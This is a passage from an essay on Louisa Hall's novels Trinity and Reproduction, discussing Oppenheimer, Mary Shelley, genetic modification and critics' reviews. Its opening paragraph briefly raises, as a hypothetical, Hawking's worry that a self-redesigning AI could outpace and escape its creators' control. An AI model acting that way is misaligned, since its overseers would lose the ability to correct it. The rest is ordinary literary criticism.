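This is a sensible answer to the danger that bad people will misuse AI, but it doesn't deal with Hawking's worry that a machine able to redesign itself might outpace the people who built it. That could happen even to a government or company with good intentions. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help, because a bomb doesn't make plans. Hall's novel comes closer to the problem than her interview does. The babybots never rebel, but Chinn, who means no harm, still loses control of what his invention does to people.

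Her answer also fits poorly with what she told Rath the same year. If robot soldiers seemed alive, her own rule would require their commanders to assume the robots could suffer, however little fear they were programmed to feel.

Hall returned to the subject in an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, "How We Feel About Robots That Feel", dated October 24, 2017. Julie Carpenter, who studies people's attachment to robots, including soldiers' attachment to the machines they work with, lists the essay among the articles and broadcasts in *Press coverage*, so it probably drew on her research. The listing gives none of the essay's cases or argument.

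Hall doesn't appear to have made any prominent statement about the chatbots that have spread since 2022, although she may have discussed them in interviews for *Reproduction*. A product similar to the babybot has gone on sale. Carpenter also lists a 2025 article from the news site Rest of World about dolls that run on ChatGPT and play the part of seven-year-olds. Their elderly owners treat them like grandchildren.

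## Scientists and their creations in "Trinity" and "Reproduction"

### From *Speak* to Oppenheimer

While researching *Speak*, Hall kept thinking about scientists who want knowledge for its own sake and take military money to pursue it, sometimes with alarming results. She told Tablet that this "led me directly to Oppenheimer". Her reading on computers would have given her examples such as Weizenbaum's work on ELIZA, which the Defense Department's research agency partly funded.

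J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was a theoretical physicist at Berkeley before he took charge of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. His staff tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. He later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, argued for arms control and at first opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission held hearings on whether he was a security risk and revoked his clearance.

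Hall took the form of *Trinity* from those hearings. While reading *American Prometheus*, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, she noticed that almost all his friends and colleagues ended up admitting they didn't entirely understand his decisions. She told Croft that a series of testimonials might suit a book about how hard it is to know someone when a great deal depends on it. She thought the biography was as complete as one could be, but she still couldn't fully understand him. She quoted Virginia Woolf's remark that biographers give only the "husk" of a life, while fiction can "extract the atom".

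### Seven witnesses

The seven invented witnesses in the novel all have pressing troubles of their own, as Publishers Weekly's *Trinity* and Texas Observer's *'Trinity' Offers a Beautifully Fragmented Portrait* describe:

| Witness | Contact with Oppenheimer | Private trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Casal, army intelligence officer | Follows him to a lover's apartment in 1943 | Suspects that his wife is hiding her past |
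| Grace Goodman, Women's Army Corps | Works at Los Alamos in 1945 | An affair with a married scientist |
| A former Berkeley colleague | Entertains him and his wife in Paris after the war | A faulty memory |
| Sally Connelly, secretary | Works for him at Princeton in 1954 | An eating disorder and her sister's death |
| Lia Peon, neighbor | Knows him on the island of St. John | Has fled persecution as a lesbian in Washington |
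| A student at a New England prep school | Hears him speak during his political exile | Growing up |
| Helen Childs, journalist | Interviews him in 1966 | Her husband's infidelity |

Each chapter opens with a short passage about Oppenheimer in the last hours and minutes before the test (Kirkus Reviews, 2018). This countdown keeps bringing the novel back to July 1945 as the witnesses' accounts move further from that date.

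Oppenheimer, his wife Kitty and his former lover, the physician Jean Tatlock, do not narrate *Trinity*, though TIME (2018) mistakenly lists Tatlock among the narrators. Hall told Croft that in a book about how hard it is to know people, she didn't feel confident "stepping into the minds of real people", so she wrote about them through invented characters who are "all versions of me". She had been more willing to do this in *Speak*, where she wrote letters in Alan Turing's voice, possibly because his real letters had taught her how he sounded.

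A drawback of her decision is that the reader never hears from Kitty or Tatlock, though Hall thinks the women in Oppenheimer's life may explain him better than anything else. She mentions a theory that he took up war work to impress Kitty, and says most historians believe he named the Trinity test with Tatlock in mind. Tatlock had apparently introduced him to the John Donne poem behind the name. Hall likes to think that leaving out the women's own accounts makes them more mysterious. It does, but it also spares her from having to decide what they knew.

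### Measuring a person

Hall also took an idea from quantum physics, Oppenheimer's own field. She told Tablet that in that field, measuring things changes them, and pinning down one aspect of a thing makes the others less familiar. The journalist in the last testimony applies this to people, reflecting that we can't be certain of anyone else's feelings, any more than we can know both "the velocity and the position of a particle" at once.

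Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is usually written Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2, where Δx is the spread in a particle's possible positions, Δp is the spread in its momentum (its mass times its velocity), and ħ is a very small constant. If one spread shrinks far enough, the other has to grow. Hall uses the principle as a metaphor. The limit is far too small to matter for anything as large as a human being, so the physics gives no reason to think that people are unknowable.

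It suits a man who behaved differently depending on who was watching. Hall says that Oppenheimer was always telling the story of who he was, and that the versions contradicted each other. In the novel, though, the witnesses, whom Hall calls "little Oppenheimers", usually change more than he does. Casal's surveillance of him leaves Casal doubting his own marriage: "because I couldn't understand Opp, I couldn't trust myself to understand anyone".

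The metaphor is less helpful for lies. Hall told Croft that a mystery is something about another person that we can never solve, and that accepting this is part of love, whereas a lie assumes "that an answer is there to be gotten". On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, a particle has no exact position and velocity to discover. But Oppenheimer "lied a lot", in Hall's words, and some questions about him, such as what he knew in the summer of 1945, have ordinary answers.

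### What Hall can forgive

Hall has a lot of sympathy for the scientists who made the bomb. She told Croft that many of them, including Oppenheimer, went to Los Alamos imagining a weapon so terrible that a single demonstration would end war forever. Most didn't imagine that anyone would drop it on a Japanese city. She can therefore forgive Oppenheimer for leading the project, but she finds it harder to forgive him for always saying, when asked later in life, that he felt no guilt. She thinks we should take responsibility for pain we have caused, even if we caused it indirectly or before we fully understood what we were doing.

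But Hall concedes that as the months passed he understood "more and more clearly" that the military would use the bombs on Japan. That weakens the excuse considerably, because someone who joined in ignorance in 1943 could still have objected or resigned once he knew more. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb.

Oppenheimer also did more than stay. In May 1945 the committee choosing targets met in his office, and in June he and three other physicists advised the government that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Hall is right that he lacked some facts, particularly about the long-term devastation, but he knew the plan was to destroy a city. Her forgiveness therefore makes sense for his decision to take the job and for harm he couldn't have foreseen, but not for his advice that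 June.

There is still a case for judging the later denials more harshly. In 1945 he was working quickly, during a war, with incomplete information. None of that applied twenty years later, when he could have given a plain account of his part.

"Always said no" is fair only for Oppenheimer's later years. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and in 1947 he said in a lecture that physicists had "known sin". Fortune (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's criticism of such statements: "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Oppenheimer sometimes encouraged the idea that the bomb was his personal creation, though it was the product of an enormous scientific, industrial and military operation. If he had admitted only to what he himself had done, such as the advice he gave in June, he would have avoided both evasion and vanity.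 Hall probably wants something close to this, since she asks him to take responsibility for harm and not simply to feel bad.

She was less definite with Tablet. Asked whether Oppenheimer regretted his part in the bomb, she hesitated and called herself "congenitally incapable of coming to a firm opinion on anything". She then talked about his schooling at the Ethical Culture School in New York, which belonged to a movement that valued good deeds over religious creeds. Hall thinks it left him with a moral perfectionism that clashed with an intense fear of the evil inside him. He had to keep proving that he was good, and sometimes he rebelled against this demand on the grounds that he hadn't chosen to drop the bombs. This is a plausible explanation of the denials, though it doesn't excuse them.

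The novel ends closer to pity. Helen Childs, watching the dying Oppenheimer, sees "how small and how weak he really was" and feels sorry for what he has suffered because of the suffering he caused.

### Reviews and prizes for *Trinity*

Most reviewers admired the book. Andrea Barrett called it a "brilliant third novel" in *The New York Times*, and BookPage (2018) called it a masterpiece. In the *Financial Times*, Erica Wagner described it as "a novel of the unseen and finally, the unknowable". Hall's British publisher, Little, Brown, quotes that line in its publicity but omits Wagner's reservations, which appear on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. Wagner thought the last testimony strayed too far from Oppenheimer for too long, and that Helen Childs sounded too much like Sally Connelly. Kirkus Reviews also found the last testimony too long.

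Kim McLarin (2018), reviewing *Trinity* for *The Washington Post*, found it "intelligent, elegant and yet strangely elusive", and less than the sum of its parts. She wrote that the witnesses are more interested in their own lives than in Oppenheimer, "and thus so are we", and that he is as vague at the end as at the start. McLarin could see that this was deliberate, but she didn't think it would satisfy readers of fiction. The blogger behind Mal Warwick on Books complained more bluntly that the cover and title had led him to expect a book about Oppenheimer. *The Texas Observer*, however, thought the gamble of revealing more about the witnesses than about Oppenheimer "pays off beautifully".

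McLarin has a point. After one or two testimonies, readers realize that nobody will explain Oppenheimer, so the later witnesses have to be interesting in themselves. Most reviewers found them interesting, though Helen Childs is the witness most likely to be an exception.

*Trinity* won the 2018 Langum Prize in American Historical Fiction, which goes to a book that is excellent as both fiction and history. Reading the Past's *The 2018 Langum Prize in American Historical Fiction* (2019) quotes the press release, which praised the novel for revealing "emotional truths that history cannot". The novel was also one of six books shortlisted for the 2019 International Dylan Thomas Prize, a £30,000 award for writers aged 39 or under, according to The Bookseller's *Debuts dominate International Dylan Thomas Prize shortlist* (2019). Swansea University's *2019 longlist* (2019) records that Guy Gunaratne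 won for *In Our Mad and Furious City*.

### The abandoned novel about Mary Shelley

*Reproduction* is autofiction, so its narrator closely resembles Hall, but the book isn't a factual record of her life. The unnamed narrator, a novelist who teaches writing, begins a novel about Mary Shelley in 2018, when she is pregnant for the first time. She has a miscarriage, later gives birth to a daughter, and then loses another pregnancy. Along the way she gives up the novel but stays interested in Shelley, who began *Frankenstein* in 1816, the year after her first baby died.

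Hall (2023) writes in the BookPage essay *Louisa Hall on writing labor and 'Reproduction'* that she had looked for novels that described childbirth from the inside and found few. Tolstoy and Karl Ove Knausgaard show it through a man's eyes. Toni Morrison covers it in a page of *Beloved*, and Elena Ferrante in a sentence or two. Hall thinks such descriptions are rare partly because pain is so hard to put into words. She cites Elaine Scarry's argument in *The Body in Pain* that pain resists expression, and that expressing it takes away some of its awfulness.

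The best labor scene Hall found was Victor Frankenstein making his creature. Victor repeatedly calls the work his "labour" and insists that no one can "conceive" of what he felt. The work takes several seasons and leaves him ill for months, and Shelley describes it in seven repetitive pages of graves and eyeballs. Hall wonders whether Shelley had to give the scene to a man and leave out the baby for readers to tolerate so much pain.

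This reading of those pages is persuasive, but it matters as much that Victor runs away as soon as the creature opens its eyes. Many readers think deserting the creature is a worse crime than making it. Hall judges Oppenheimer similarly, forgiving him for making the bomb but not for refusing to answer for it, although she doesn't seem to have compared the two men herself.

### Anna and genetic modification

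The last of the novel's three sections, "Science Fiction", is about Anna, an old friend of the narrator's who works on genetic engineering. Anna is trying to have a child through in vitro fertilization with a sperm donor, but none of her embryos is viable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A new novel distills a horror as old as "Frankenstein"* (2023). She becomes willing to consider genetic modification and eventually has an embryo transfer "of her own devising", as Julianne McCobin puts it in The Millions' *In Louisa Hall's 'Reproduction,' Motherhood Is Otherworldly* (2023). The narrator calls her "a woman Frankenstein of the twenty-first century".

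Hall borrows the structure of *Frankenstein* for this part. In Shelley's novel, an Arctic explorer, Robert Walton, meets Victor and writes down his story in letters home. The narrator of *Reproduction* likewise tells Anna's story. She had tried to write about a famous woman she could know only from books, but ends up writing about a living friend, whom she often misjudges. Similarly, in *Trinity*, people with problems of their own try to make sense of a scientist.

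Anna argues in her defense that nothing about pregnancy is "natural" any more, in a world where people eat chickens raised on antibiotics. In the novel's words, "what was natural was death in childbirth". This is a good answer to anyone who objects to genetic modification simply because it is unnatural, but it doesn't address the risk of a mistake. A change made to an early embryo can end up in the eggs or sperm of the person it becomes, so later generations might inherit an error that none of them agreed to.

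Like Oppenheimer in Hall's account, Anna would be acting without full knowledge, but she experiments on her own body. While injecting herself with hormones, she feels like both the mad scientist and the doctors' monster. If the experiment works, she will have to live with the result and look after it. The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered the consequences of Oppenheimer's work, while he could go on giving interviews about it. But Anna's willingness to suffer doesn't settle whether she should go ahead, because a child with a damaged genome would suffer too.

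### Reviews of *Reproduction*

Critics generally preferred the chapters of *Reproduction* about pregnancy to the story about science. In *The Guardian*, Lara Feigel thought the book's triumph was revealing "the uncanny peculiarity of pregnancy and childbirth". Ferri, in the *Los Angeles Times*, called the novel "devastating and sharp" but found its account of pregnancy and birth more powerful than its science fiction. Kirkus Reviews (2023) found it "strange, enthralling" but warned that it was not for readers who want plot and a large cast of fully formed characters. A less favorable review on Book Marks objected to the novel's "frequently glib" tone about current horrors such as mass shootings and climate change. Another found the novel's lack of focus harder to defend once Hall tried to match Shelley on the dangers of science.

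McCobin admired Hall's descriptions of loneliness during and after pregnancy, but was surprised to find the IVF story "in many ways, stereotypical". Anna turns to IVF after an abusive relationship, when she is running out of time, and the book treats her choice as an ethical problem from the start. This is a reasonable complaint about a novel that is otherwise careful about the stories people tell about pregnancy. McCobin was more convinced by the friendship, in which the two women compete and say the wrong things. The friendship made her notice that the narrator had found it much easier to feel close to Mary Shelley, whose story was already over.
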